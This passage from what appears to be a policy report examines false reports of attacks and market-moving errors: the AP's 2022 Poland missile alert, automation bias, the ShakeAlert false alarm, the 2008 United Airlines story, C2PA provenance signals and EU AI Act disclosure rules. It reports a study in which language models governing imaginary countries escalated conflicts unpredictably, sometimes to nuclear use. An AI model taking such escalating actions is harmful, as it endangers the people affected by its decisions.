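Whether officials should believe a report of an attack depends on three numbers: how likely an attack was before the report appeared, how often real attacks get reported, and how often false reports appear when there is no attack. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, combines them:

chance of attack given a headline = (attack hours with a headline) ÷ (all hours with a headline)

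Suppose, using invented figures, that an attack occurs in 1 hour in 10,000, that 90 percent of attacks are reported within the hour, and that false reports appear in 1 quiet hour in 1,000. A million hours would then include 100 attacks, 90 of them reported within the hour, and about 1,000 false reports. Only 90 of the roughly 1,090 reports would be true, so the chance that a given report was true would be about 8 percent.

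If troops are massed on the border and the hourly chance of an attack is 1 in 100, there will be about 100 attacks in 10,000 hours. The outlet will correctly report 90 of them and publish about 10 false headlines in the other 9,900 hours. The same headline from the same outlet now implies a 90 percent chance of an attack. Both results change if false reports become ten times as common.

| Chance of attack in that hour, before any headline | False reports in 1 quiet hour in 1,000 | False reports in 1 quiet hour in 100 |
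|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 8% | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 48% |

The top row's rate of 1 in 10,000 an hour fits most of the world most of the time, and if anything it is too high, since it implies an attack about every 14 months. Officials should therefore treat a lone headline as probably wrong in calm conditions, but take it very seriously in the conditions of the bottom row. Bloomberg published its invasion headline in February 2022 under conditions somewhere between the two, which is a large part of why it was dangerous.

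The table's two columns are harder to separate in practice, because false reports are most common when an attack is most likely. Newsrooms store invasion headlines when they expect an invasion, people on social media mistake old footage for an attack when they fear one, and hoaxers gain most when tensions are high. In a crisis, the 48 percent in the bottom right corner may therefore be closer to the truth than the 90 percent beside it. Cheap AI-written news could lower the figure further. Officials would then be harder to fool, but they would also respond less to true warnings.

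Copied reports distort the calculation more than anything else. In the calm case, a second headline from an outlet that has checked the story independently and makes errors at the same rate would raise the chance of an attack from 8 percent to about 99 percent. A second headline that merely repeats the first should leave it at 8 percent. An official who can't tell the two apart could become almost certain of an attack because of one mistaken report.

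A government's own sensors can lower the chance of attack that a headline implies. In the tense case, that chance is 90 percent. If border radar that would detect 99 in 100 real attacks shows nothing, the chance falls to about 8 percent. If the radar would detect only 95, the chance is still about 31 percent, which is too high for any general to ignore. Radar also would not show sabotage, a cyberattack or a ship's cargo.

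Officials can reasonably act on a report they think is probably false. If putting forces on alert would do little harm and a surprise attack would do a great deal, an 8 percent chance that the report is true is enough to justify an alert. Traders who bought on the tariff headline of April 2025 without quite believing it reasoned the same way. But each government can see the other's alert and will treat it as evidence when making its own estimate.

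### The case for worrying, and the reply

Scholars of nuclear risk made this argument well before AI could write a convincing dispatch. *Three Tweets to Midnight* (2020), a book edited by Harold Trinkunas, Herbert Lin and Benjamin Loehrke, examines how social media might affect leaders in a nuclear crisis. False information could reach a leader directly, as it reached Asif, or it could reach the public first. In the second case, the leader might know that a story was false and still face crowds demanding retaliation before the denial had spread. This second route matters because Bayes' rule and good radar do not protect against it. In one chapter, the political scientist Kelly Greenhill discusses rumour and other unverified information as a cause of escalation.

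Recent writing gives more attention to deepfakes, fabricated videos, images or voices made with AI. Erin Dumbacher, a nuclear security specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in December 2025 that deepfakes could help convince a leader that an attack was on its way. In January 2026, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* set its Doomsday Clock, a symbolic measure of danger, to 85 seconds to midnight. One of its many reasons was that AI could make disinformation campaigns more powerful. NTI cites Asif's tweet as a warning of what might happen if a similar incident occurred during a diplomatic crisis.

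The counterargument is that governments do not learn of attacks from the news. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* explains that the United States' command system draws on equipment on the ground, in the air, at sea and in space. American officers expect a missile warning to show up on two kinds of sensor, satellites and radar, before they call it an attack. Hotlines let governments ask each other what is going on. Above all, no war is known to have begun because a government believed a false news report of an attack.

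Warning systems have also produced false signals. On 9 November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the live computers of NORAD, the North American air defence command, and screens showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, but officers checked the raw satellite and radar data, saw no missiles and ended the alarm within minutes. The cause was much the same as in the Hawaii alert. Because an independent check caught a false signal far more credible than any headline, the episode supports the sceptics more than it supports the scholars who worry.

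The Gulf of Tonkin incident is the hardest case for sceptics. On 4 August 1964 the crews of two American destroyers off North Vietnam reported that they were under attack. The commander on the scene soon cabled that freak weather and overeager sonar operators might explain the reports, and suggested a full evaluation before any further action. President Lyndon Johnson ordered air strikes that night, and Congress gave him broad authority to use force three days later. Historians now agree that the attack never happened. The war in Vietnam had other causes, and Johnson's advisers had been considering air strikes for months. But the false report led to bombing within hours, even though officials had their own ships and intercepts. Like the report about the Chinese ship, it was trusted because it was an internal message.

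If the danger lies mainly in internal reports, the sceptics are right about headlines but should still be concerned, because AI is now entering the systems that are supposed to provide an independent check on the news. A chatbot that combines public posts with secret intercepts may carry a false news story into an intelligence report, where it would look like confirmation. There is no evidence that this happened with the Chinese ship, and the public information the chatbot used may have been accurate.

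A hotline helps only if the other side answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence chiefs, and China declined. The hotline did help in the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. On the night of 8 May, Indian television channels falsely announced that the Indian navy had struck the port of Karachi. Pakistan knew that its port was intact, and on 10 May senior officers from the two armies agreed a ceasefire by telephone. The false reports did not prevent the ceasefire, but it is impossible to tell whether they made the fighting worse in the meantime, because both countries were carrying out real strikes.

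The absence of a war so far is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If a hundred false reports had reached governments and none had caused a war, the chance of war per report could still be as high as 3 percent, by a standard statistical rule of thumb. The actual number of reports is unknown because governments rarely publicise near misses. The story of the Chinese ship took months to come out, and then only through anonymous sources.

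### What experiments have tested

No well-known experiment has shown real decision-makers a false headline during a simulated crisis and measured how much closer it brought them to war, but several studies test parts of this question.

Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer published a study of a wargame with 580 players in *International Organization* in 2023. Some players learned that the enemy might be able to hack their nuclear command system, and others learned that they could hack the enemy's. Doubt about their own systems did not push players into using nuclear weapons first, but players confident in their own hacking were more aggressive. If that carries over to news, an official who distrusts every report may be less dangerous than one who is sure of a wrong report. The players who felt vulnerable did become more willing to automate decisions or hand them to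 lower-ranking officers, which would leave fewer people to catch a false signal.

Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger tested whether deepfakes deceive people more easily than older kinds of fake. They presented Americans with invented political scandals as video, audio or text. Nearly half of the participants believed the deepfake videos, but about as many believed the same scandals in the other formats. This fits the comparison between the AP hoax and the Pentagon picture, in which the source seemed to matter more than the technology. However, the participants were ordinary citizens judging scandals, while a general judging a video of missile launches would have other information and much more at stake.

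Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five language models run the governments of eight imaginary countries. All five escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases the escalation went as far as the use of nuclear weapons. The models are now old, and because the researchers gave them accurate information, the study does not show how a model would treat a false report.

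The missing experiment would not be hard to design. Teams of former officials would play through the same border crisis, each with its own radar and diplomatic reports showing no attack. Some teams would also see a false headline, others would see it repeated by four outlets, and a control group would see no headline. Researchers would record which teams put forces on alert and whether the team playing the other country responded. A second version could put the false claim in an intelligence summary instead of a headline. The case of the Chinese ship suggests that this version would produce more alerts.

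## Human approval before release, and the 2022 report of Russian missiles in Poland

On 15 November 2022, as Russia fired its biggest barrage yet at Ukraine's energy facilities, an explosion at a grain facility in the Polish village of Przewodów, a few miles from the Ukrainian border, killed two people. At 1:41 p.m. Eastern time the Associated Press, citing a senior US intelligence official, sent an alert that "Russian missiles crossed into NATO member Poland, killing two people". NATO's members have promised to treat an attack on one as an attack on all.

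The missile was Russian-made, but Ukraine had most likely fired it to defend against the Russian attack. An editor considered the claim and approved it, and no software fault or hacker was involved.

### Nine minutes on Slack

Semafor's *AP fired a reporter after a dangerous blunder* reconstructs the discussion from Slack messages. At 1:32 p.m. James LaPorta, a national security reporter, wrote that a senior US intelligence source had told him Russian missiles had crossed into Moldova and Poland. He described the source as "vetted by Ron Nixon", an AP vice president. Lisa Leff, an editor on the European desk, asked whether to send an alert or wait for another source. LaPorta replied that the decision was "above my pay grade". He was at a doctor's appointment and had passed on everything he knew.

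One editor favoured publishing because she couldn't "imagine a U.S. intelligence official would be wrong on this", according to TheBlaze's *Associated Press reporter canned over report suggesting Russia had launched a missile*, citing *The Washington Post*. Zeina Karam, the deputy European news editor, then approved the alert, writing "Yes should be ok I see source vetted by @rnixon" in a message quoted by Fox News.

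Nixon had approved the same source for earlier stories but knew nothing about this tip. Bauder (2022) explains in *AP fires reporter, reviews sourcing rules after Poland missile-strike error* that a manager who knows the source's identity must approve each use. The AP also wants a second source unless an authoritative figure gives information so detailed that nobody could doubt it, and a one-line tip about missiles was hardly that detailed.

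The approval step worked only in the sense that an editor with the authority to publish approved the alert before it went out. The checks she relied on had not happened, though they probably would not have stopped the alert. Nixon had trusted this source before and might well have done so again. The AP also soon found a second source. A later version of the story, Associated Press' *AP source* (2022), cites this person as confirming that "apparent Russian missiles" had struck Poland.

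AP staff did not think the tip was deliberate misinformation, and Semafor suggests that it may have reflected what senior officials believed in the first minutes. If so, the second person could have been passing on the same early assessment. Vetting establishes that a source is who they claim to be and is in a position to know, but not that the government's early assessment is right.

Polish media had already reported the strike, so it would have been safer for the AP to report two deaths near the Ukrainian border and leave out whose missile it was until somebody had examined the wreckage.

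### A day to correct

Thousands of news outlets received the alert, and some, including Reuters, repeated it, crediting the AP. Fox News cited its own US official within minutes. A CBS reporter said the missiles could have come from either side, but the CBS tweet promoting his report blamed Russia, according to The Spokesman-Review's *How an anonymous source raised false alarm of Russian strike on Poland*.

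By that evening in the United States, President Joe Biden had called a launch from Russia "unlikely" (Michigan Public, 2022). Shortly after midnight, the AP warned newsrooms that three US officials had contradicted its original story. It replaced the story with a correction on Wednesday afternoon, about a day after the alert. Hawaii corrected its alert in only 38 minutes, but its staff knew the truth almost at once, whereas the AP had to wait for officials to work it out.

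NATO leaders held an emergency meeting, and within hours American and European officials were playing down the possibility of a deliberate attack. Nothing suggests that the alert pushed a government towards retaliation. The mistake seems to have started with an official who believed it and passed it to the press. The report still did harm, because Dmitry Medvedev, Russia's former president, used the episode as proof that the West was moving closer to world war.

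The AP dismissed LaPorta on 21 November. It told *The Washington Post* that it did not expect to discipline the editors, though Bauder reported a day later, without details, that the company had taken other disciplinary action. John Daniszewski, the standards editor, reminded all staff of the rules on anonymous sources, which he wrote "can become muddled" when a reporter puts anonymous information straight into a Slack channel. The AP reviewed its standards but does not appear to have announced any new rule.

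The reporter's message said "vetted by Ron Nixon", which could mean that Nixon had approved either the source or the claim. Karam thought he had approved the claim. Firing the reporter did not address this ambiguity. A form with fields for who had confirmed the claim, and when, would have shown that confirmation was missing, as it would have at CNBC during the tariff rumour.

### What newsrooms now require for AI

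News organisations have extended the requirement for human approval to AI. In its 2023 rules, the AP told staff to treat any generative AI output as "unvetted source material" (Associated Press). It later allowed trials in which a model translated stories into Spanish and staff translators edited the result (America's Newspapers, *AP updates guidance on generative AI standards*). The July 2026 version also permits AI for early-stage research, transcription and document summaries, but not as a replacement for source verification or fact-checking, MediaPost reports.

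The BBC's 2025 guidelines require human oversight and editorial approval for anything that uses AI, according to Broadcast's *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines*. Independent producers who want to use AI must have a senior editorial figure accountable for it. Rhodri Talfan Davies, a BBC executive, told IBC that AI often speeds up the work but "does not remove the need for human oversight given the risk of error".

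The AP's 2023 wording is the most demanding of these because it specifies what kind of check the reviewer should make. An editor who treats an AI summary as an unvetted tip has to find the original and compare the two. "Oversight" and "approval" could mean the same check or only a quick look at the summary.

The invented quotation from Pierre Poilievre in *The New York Times* is an example of an error that a quick check can miss. It appeared in an article of 15 April 2026 by the paper's Canada bureau chief and was corrected weeks later, according to Arab News' *NYT warns freelancers over AI use following string of accidents*. The quotation presumably sounded like him, so an editor reading for sense would have had no reason to question it. Only someone who looked for the speech would have noticed that it did not exist.

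### Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act

European law now gives publishers a reason to have a person review AI-generated text. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act has required organisations to disclose when AI has generated or manipulated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. For systems already on the market, AI developers had until 2 December 2026 to meet a separate duty to add machine-readable marks.

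The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, explain what counts as review. Someone with relevant knowledge must deliberately examine the substance and, at a minimum, check the facts. A spell-check, cursory approval or a check by another AI system does not qualify. The exemption lapses if AI makes a substantive change after an editor has signed off. The full text (European Commission, 2026) includes an example close to the Hawaii case, in which a safety warning written by AI is exempt if a public official approves it before it goes out. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller firms.

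Enforcement may be difficult. About 190 organisations had signed a voluntary code of practice by the end of July, according to the European Commission. The code lets media companies already bound by editorial standards rely on their existing procedures. Other signatories must identify who is responsible and describe how they organise review, but the code does not require them to document the review of each text (European Commission, 2026). An inspector could therefore be unable to tell from a newsroom's policy whether anyone had read a particular alert.

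No regulator appears to have said whether a journalist's check counts as deliberate examination when the alert often goes out within six seconds, as with Reuters' Fact Genie.

The law would also have done little about the AI headlines described earlier. Grok's false report of an attack on Tel Aviv reached the public without review, so X would have had to label it, but X already warned readers that Grok could make mistakes. Apple's notification summaries probably fall outside the clause, because the guidelines exclude a chatbot's news summary that only the person who asked for it can see, and each Apple summary appeared on one phone. Article 50(4) requires disclosure, so a publisher that correctly labels a false report has complied with it.

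### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose an agency prepares 1,000 automated alerts a day and 0.5 percent of them are wrong. Without review, it publishes 5 wrong alerts a day. A reviewer who catches 80 percent of the errors cuts that to 1 a day. A second reviewer who also catches 80 percent, and whose misses are independent of the first reviewer's, cuts it to one every five days.

Now suppose that half of the first reviewer's misses come from a bad source that both reviewers trust. The second reviewer catches none of those, so 0.5 a day get through. The other 0.5 are ordinary slips. The second reviewer catches 80 percent of them, so another 0.1 get through, for a total of 0.6 a day.

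| Arrangement | Wrong alerts published per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 5 | 1,825 |
| One reviewer | 1 | 365 |
| Two independent reviewers | 0.2 | 73 |
| Two reviewers who trust the same bad source | 0.6 | 219 |
| Three reviewers who trust the same bad source | 0.52 | 190 |

The third reviewer adds almost nothing, and no number of extra reviewers will bring the figure below 0.5, but one phone call to someone who doesn't depend on the bad source could do so.

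The AP's Slack discussion of the tip resembles the bottom of the table. Several people took part, but they all relied on the same official and the same assurance about Nixon, so together they provided little more than one check.

Delay is a bigger obstacle to a second review than labour. Reuters would need about 28 hours of work a day to give each of its 100,000 monthly business alerts 30 seconds of extra attention, or roughly six minutes a day from each journalist who handles them, but its clients would object to receiving alerts 30 seconds later. An agency could avoid most of the objection by reserving the second review for alerts about wars, attacks and deaths, which are a small fraction of the total.

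### Why people accept what a machine gives them

The 80 percent figure is an assumption, and experiments suggest it is optimistic for reviewers who work from a machine's suggestions. Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to accept such suggestions without enough checking.

In a study Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999, 80 students flew a simulated aircraft with gauges that were always accurate. Half also had a computer aid that pointed out problems and recommended actions, and was usually but not always right. When the aid failed to mention a problem, the students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, about two-thirds followed it, even though the gauges contradicted it.

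Professionals can also be misled by automated suggestions. In a 2023 study in *Radiology*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20 percent of the time and the most experienced 46 percent.

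If news editors behaved like the least experienced radiologists, they would let through 4 of the 5 wrong alerts a day instead of 1. The comparison is rough, because classifying a mammogram is a hard judgement, whereas an editor can often check an alert against a document. It fits better when the alert is about an event the editor cannot see, and the machine's wording may be the only information available.

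People miss rare errors more often than common ones, even without a machine's advice. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, a task modelled on screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 image in 100 did. An editor who checks 1,000 alerts to find 5 bad ones is looking for something rarer still, although reading text is a different task from searching a picture.

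A second person may not help much either. Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and Rosenblatt repeated the flight experiment with two-person crews in 2000 and found them as likely as people working alone to miss what the aid missed and to follow its bad advice. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow bad advice, but not less likely to miss what the aid missed. Two colleagues looking at one screen may therefore fall far short of the independent reviewer assumed in the calculation.

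Changing what reviewers see, and when, is more promising. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested designs that made people think before accepting an AI's advice, such as having them decide first or wait for the suggestion. In a task where 199 participants chose healthier ingredients for meals, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than showing the AI's explanation did, but participants liked them least. A newsroom could similarly show the editor the source document and ask for the main fact before revealing the machine's alert, though this would take longer than six seconds.

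### Earthquake warnings, where nobody has time to approve

Some warnings, such as those for earthquakes, would come too late if a person had to approve them. An earthquake sends out fast, fairly weak waves, followed by slower waves that do most of the damage. Sensors near the epicentre can detect the fast waves, and a radio or internet signal can outrun the slow ones. For someone 60 kilometres away, with the damaging waves travelling at about 3.5 kilometres a second, strong shaking arrives about 17 seconds after the earthquake starts. If the software needs 5 seconds to detect the earthquake, that leaves 12 seconds, minus the time the alert takes to reach a phone. An officer who took 10 seconds to read and approve the alert would cut the warning to 2 seconds at most.

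The US Geological Survey's ShakeAlert system, which covers California, Oregon and Washington, therefore sends its warnings automatically. It relies on agreement among several sensors instead of a person's approval. A passing lorry can shake one seismometer, but it won't shake others many kilometres away at the times an earthquake would. ShakeAlert has nearly 1,700 stations of its own and also takes data from neighbouring states, according to a news article on the website of California congressman Kevin Mullin.

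At 8:06 a.m. on 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert warned of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. The warning reached people as far away as the San Francisco Bay Area, nearly 200 miles from there. The U.S. Geological Survey cancelled it several minutes later, according to Fang (2025) in *alerts for magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada were a false alarm*, or after roughly an hour, according to Fox Weather's *USGS says Nevada magnitude 5.9 earthquake didn't happen*. Robert de Groot, who leads ShakeAlert's operations team, told KQED that it was the first completely false alert the system had delivered because of something in the field.

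Readings from five stations had seemed to agree. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026), a preliminary account, attributes three of them to one communications fault between Reno and the data processing centres. The fourth came from a broken seismometer, and the fifth from a station in a built-up area that had picked up local noise. Software safeguards against such readings "proved insufficient".

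The same arithmetic applies to stations as to the two reviewers. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of five stations has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving a false reading at any given moment. If their faults are independent, the chance that all five give false readings at once is 1 in a thousand trillion. But if three of them share a link that also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, only three separate faults have to coincide, and the chance rises to 1 in a billion, which is still tiny but a million times greater.

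One remedy is to count connections instead of stations, so that three readings over one link count as one. Another is to check whether other stations are quiet, since a real magnitude 5.9 earthquake would shake many seismometers around Carson City. The Survey says it is changing how its software recognises false triggers, but gives no details.

The false alarm is a weak argument for requiring a person to approve ShakeAlert's alerts. People who take cover and feel no shaking know within a minute or so that the alert was wrong, and they have lost little. A system that waited for approval would fail in every real earthquake. Officials might lose some of the public's trust if false alerts became common, but a single one in the system's history is a small drawback.

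Missile warnings allow more time. Hawaii's officials expected to have 12 to 15 minutes, enough to involve the second officer the state now requires. War news seldom needs to reach the public within seconds, and the customers who need it that fast are mainly traders. People in Przewodów did not need the AP to tell them about the explosion, and nobody elsewhere had to take cover because of it.

An agency that still wants to automate crisis alerts could adapt ShakeAlert's method and the later fix to it. Software could hold an alert until independent sources had reported the event, such as a ministry, a reporter near the scene and a satellite that detects fires. It could also check whether any source that should have reported the event had not. In the Polish case, the first test would have confirmed an explosion within an hour. Neither test would have shown who fired the missile, because an air-defence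 missile that missed its target and a missile aimed at the village would produce much the same reports.

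## Provenance signals, and the old United Airlines story taken for new in 2008

On Monday 8 September 2008, shares in the parent company of United Airlines lost about three-quarters of their value within minutes because traders had read that it was filing for bankruptcy. The news came from a *Chicago Tribune* article that was accurate when it was published in December 2002. The online copy had no date of its own, and software, then people, treated it as new.

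### How the article resurfaced

The article was in an online archive that the Tribune Company's newspapers shared. At 1:00 a.m. Eastern time on Sunday 7 September, someone opened it on the website of the *Sun Sentinel* in Florida. Tribune Company's *Tribune Says Confusion Over 2002 Article Started with Google Search Agent* (2008) suggests that this one visit was enough to put a link to the article in a box of the most viewed business stories, because so few people were reading the section at that hour.

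Google's crawler, a program that reads web pages and follows their links, found no link to the old United Airlines story at 1:17. It came back at 1:36, found one and followed it. Cohen (2008), writing for Google in *Update on United Airlines story*, explained that the only date on the page was the current one, at the top. Google's software therefore indexed the article as new. The story never reached Google News's headline pages, but anyone who searched could find it, and the first reader clicked through at 1:39.

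Tribune Company and Google blamed each other. Tribune said that Google's crawler had read the same article at the same address on 2 and 3 September and had apparently treated it as old. If so, Google already had evidence that the story wasn't new. But Tribune's page put a 2008 date above the 2002 article.

Nothing more happened for about 33 hours. According to the Honolulu Advertiser, a reporter at Income Securities Advisors, a small Florida research firm, searched Google for "bankruptcy 2008" on Monday morning and found the story. At 10:53 the firm posted a summary to its subscribers on Bloomberg terminals. The reporter had the best chance of anyone to catch the mistake. The article gave United's share price as 97 cents, when the shares were trading at around $12, and Tribune pointed out that the readers' comments beneath it were dated 2002.

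### Three minutes down, a week back

Carvalho, Klagge and Moench (2009), in *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock*, reconstructed the trading from price records and press reports:

- 10:53 a.m.: the shares stood at $11.85.
- 10:57: the price began to fall sharply.
- 11:00: it reached $3.00.
- About 11:07: the Nasdaq exchange halted trading, with the price already back at around $8.
- 12:30 p.m.: trading resumed near $11.25.
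- Close: $10.92, which was 11.2 percent below Friday's close.

Bloomberg's reporters, who had not written the summary, published United's denial at 11:06. A minute later they ran a headline attributing the bankruptcy report to the Tribune, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *UAL and Bloomberg, Revisited* (2008). That headline did no damage because Nasdaq had just stopped trading. The halt lasted 83 minutes, long enough for the denials to spread, and the shares reopened fairly close to their earlier price. But Nasdaq let the earlier trades stand, so people who had sold near $3 kept their losses (Los Angeles Times' *Tribune, Google trade blame in United Airlines stock fiasco*).

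Shares in four other big American airlines, which the article was not about, fell 26 to 32 percent at their lowest. At the bottom, United and these four had together lost about $3.5 billion in market value.

The false United report affected the share price for longer than the AP hoax of 2013, whose effect wore off in minutes. Carvalho and colleagues estimated what United's share price would have been without the report, based on how it normally moved with the wider market, airline shares and the price of oil. For the rest of that week, the actual price was on average 19 percent below the estimate. It did not catch up until 16 September, the seventh trading day, although it had been public knowledge since the first afternoon that the story was six years old.

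The evidence supported none of the explanations the economists considered. United's shares had not become harder to trade, and the company's links to a troubled banking industry did not account for the gap, even though Lehman Brothers collapsed the following Monday. The economists' model explains only about 40 percent of the usual movement in United's shares, so something else about the company could have held the price down that week. But the other four airlines also recovered slowly, which makes a coincidence less likely.

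### What a trustworthy date would have changed

A plain "10 December 2002" at the top of the article would probably have been enough to keep it from being taken for new. Google's software looked for a date and used the one it found, and the reporter was searching for bankruptcies in 2008. Nobody was trying to deceive anyone, so the date did not need protection against forgery.

Proof of the source would have made things worse, since the article did come from the *Chicago Tribune*. The article's date would not have carried over to the summary on Bloomberg terminals. The research firm wrote that summary on Monday, 8 September 2008, and could correctly have given it that date.

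A trusted time-stamp is a stronger kind of date. An independent service uses cryptography to certify that an exact file existed at a certain moment, though the file may be older. If Tribune had time-stamped the article in 2002, any program could have used the stamp to reject it as news. But if Tribune had moved its archive to a new system in 2008 and time-stamped everything then, the old bankruptcy story would have had a valid 2008 stamp.

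### Content Credentials, step by step

A provenance signal is information attached to an item that lets a recipient check who issued it, when, and whether anyone altered it or used AI to make it. The main standard, known publicly as Content Credentials, comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, the BBC, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of tanks on the Ruritanian border. The steps below follow C2PA's explainer and its technical specification.

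1. **The record.** The camera writes a set of statements about the picture, such as when and where it was taken. Editing software later adds what it changed and whether it used AI.
2. **The hash.** A hash is a number of fixed length that software calculates from a file's contents. Altering a single pixel produces a different number, and nobody can in practice construct another file that gives the same one. The camera puts the picture's hash in the record, which ties the two together.
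3. **The signature.** The camera then hashes each statement, lists those hashes in a document called the claim, and signs the claim with a private key, a secret number that only the signer holds. Altering the picture or a statement means that a hash no longer matches, and altering the claim invalidates the signature.
4. **The certificate.** Anyone can test the signature with a matching public key, but they need to know whose key it is. A certificate authority, a company that checks applicants, issues a certificate that links the key to its holder, as it does for secure websites. C2PA keeps a list of the authorities it accepts.
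5. **The check.** The reader's app recalculates the hashes, tests the signature, looks up the certificate and shows a badge if everything matches.

The signer should also obtain a trusted time-stamp. Without one, the credential stops being valid when the certificate expires or the authority revokes it.

If an editor combines the tank picture with a map, the new file's record can include the picture's credential as an "ingredient". A tool that did this for text could have attached the 2002 article's credential, including its date, to the research firm's summary.

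A valid credential shows that the file has not changed since somebody signed it. C2PA (2025) states that credentials do not establish whether the information in them is true.

### The list of verified publishers

Since version 2.0 of the standard, the main signature has identified only the camera or software that produced the file. A publisher that wants its name attached must add a second signature that follows a specification from a separate body, the Creator Assertions Working Group (Kaptur's *Content provenance grows up* (2026)).

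For readers to trust the second signature, someone has to check that the signer really is the BBC. IPTC, the news standards body, does this through its Origin Verified News Publishers List. A publisher applies, IPTC verifies its identity, and a certificate authority issues the certificate. The publishers IPTC names include the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada, the German broadcasters WDR and Deutsche Welle, and AFP. IPTC confirms only their identity, not their editorial position, so a badly edited or partisan newspaper could in principle qualify.

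### Headlines and notifications

Credentials fit pictures and video well because those files have room for extra data. A headline is only a few dozen characters, which people copy from one place to another. C2PA's method for plain text turns each byte of the credential into one of 256 invisible characters and adds them to the visible words, where they survive copying and pasting. According to the documentation for *c2pa_unstructured_text*, a software library that does this, the method is a last resort under the standard. Web pages have a simpler method of their own.

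Constable and Hadley (2026), in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, objected that the scheme breaks the rules of Unicode, the standard for encoding the world's writing. The invisible characters are meant to select a variant of the preceding character, and other software may not expect thousands of them in a row. The two Unicode specialists conceded that the scheme was unlikely to disrupt searching or the display of text.

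Push notifications have a simpler problem, a lack of space. Apple limits a notification's contents to 4 kilobytes. A 2,000-byte credential, a modest size for one that includes certificates, would grow to nearly 8 kilobytes as invisible characters, because each character takes three or four bytes. A publisher could instead keep the credential on a server, which C2PA's guidance allows for text, and the phone could fetch it.

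Signing notifications sent directly would add little, because Apple already delivers alerts to the BBC's app only from a sender that holds the BBC's credentials. A signature becomes useful once a headline leaves the publisher's own channel and appears on X or in a trading firm's collection of scraped posts. It is also easiest to lose there, since a screenshot or a retyped headline doesn't include it.

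Apple's news summaries are an exception. The BBC did not write the text that appeared under its name, so its signature could not have matched that text. A rule that only signed text may appear under a publisher's name would have caught all of those errors.

### When the credential disappears

Software often removes credentials by accident. Kaptur reports that older newsroom tools strip them when a file arrives, that converting a video to another format invalidates the hash, and that the networks that deliver files to readers may leave the credential out. When the credential is missing, the reader's app finds nothing, as it would for a file that was never signed. A harmless conversion can be worse, because the credential survives but fails the check, which makes a genuine video look tampered with.

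C2PA's remedy is to hide a watermark in the picture or calculate a fingerprint from its appearance, so that an app can find the lost credential in an online store. This can work for a photograph, but a headline has too little text, since a fingerprint of three or four words would match every outlet that printed them.

Newsrooms are now using the system, mostly for pictures and video. France Télévisions signs its daily news broadcasts with a certificate on the publishers list, according to IPTC's *Media Provenance*. In April 2026, CBC/Radio-Canada and the European Broadcasting Union demonstrated a working chain from a Sony camera to the viewer's video player. Most newsrooms can't yet build such a chain, according to Kaptur. Changes to the standard are another obstacle. At the same meeting, Kate Kaye of the World Privacy Forum said that software built to early versions no longer works with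 recent checking tools (IPTC). To prevent a repeat of the United case, an archive would need credentials that still worked after six years.

Trattner, Forstner and colleagues (2026), in *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in Digital News Platforms Across Western Countries*, showed 6,114 people in the United States, Britain and Norway previews of news articles with pictures, some with a provenance label. The labels made the pictures seem more credible and raised trust in the news source. Project Reynir (2025), a Norwegian effort to bring the C2PA standard into newsrooms, reported that less trusted brands gained more.

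The experiment measured trust and credibility, not people's ability to recognise a false report. Its results are encouraging but also give some reason for concern, because if a label makes people trust whatever carries it, it will also make a genuine publisher's mistake more convincing.

### Article 50(2) and marks on AI output

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form, so that software can detect where they came from. Article 50(4) separately requires publishers to disclose AI-written text.

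The duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that came onto the market on or after that date. Older systems had until 2 December to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), so the duty now covers both. The European Commission's voluntary code of practice, published on 10 June, describes practical ways to comply. The law firm Jones Day expects the code to become an important reference point for showing compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, 2026).

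Marking a headline as AI-generated is harder than marking a picture. In one common design for text, the model favours a secret half of the vocabulary, which changes at every word. Suppose the model picks favoured words 75 percent of the time, while a person unaware of the scheme does so 50 percent of the time. A program that flags any twelve-word headline with at least nine favoured words would miss about a third of the AI-written ones and wrongly flag about 7 percent of the human-written ones. With a 400-word article, both error rates are close to zero. AI companies can instead attach a signed credential to a headline, but anyone can delete it.

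Even a perfect mark would show only that AI had produced the text. Grok's false headline about Tel Aviv and an accurate Reuters summary would both have carried one. The hoax tweet of 2013 would have had none, because a person typed it, and the lack of a mark might even have made it more believable. In experiments with fact-checkers' warnings, readers who saw warnings on some false headlines rated the false headlines without warnings as more accurate than readers who saw no warnings did.

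### An impostor, a mistake and a stolen password

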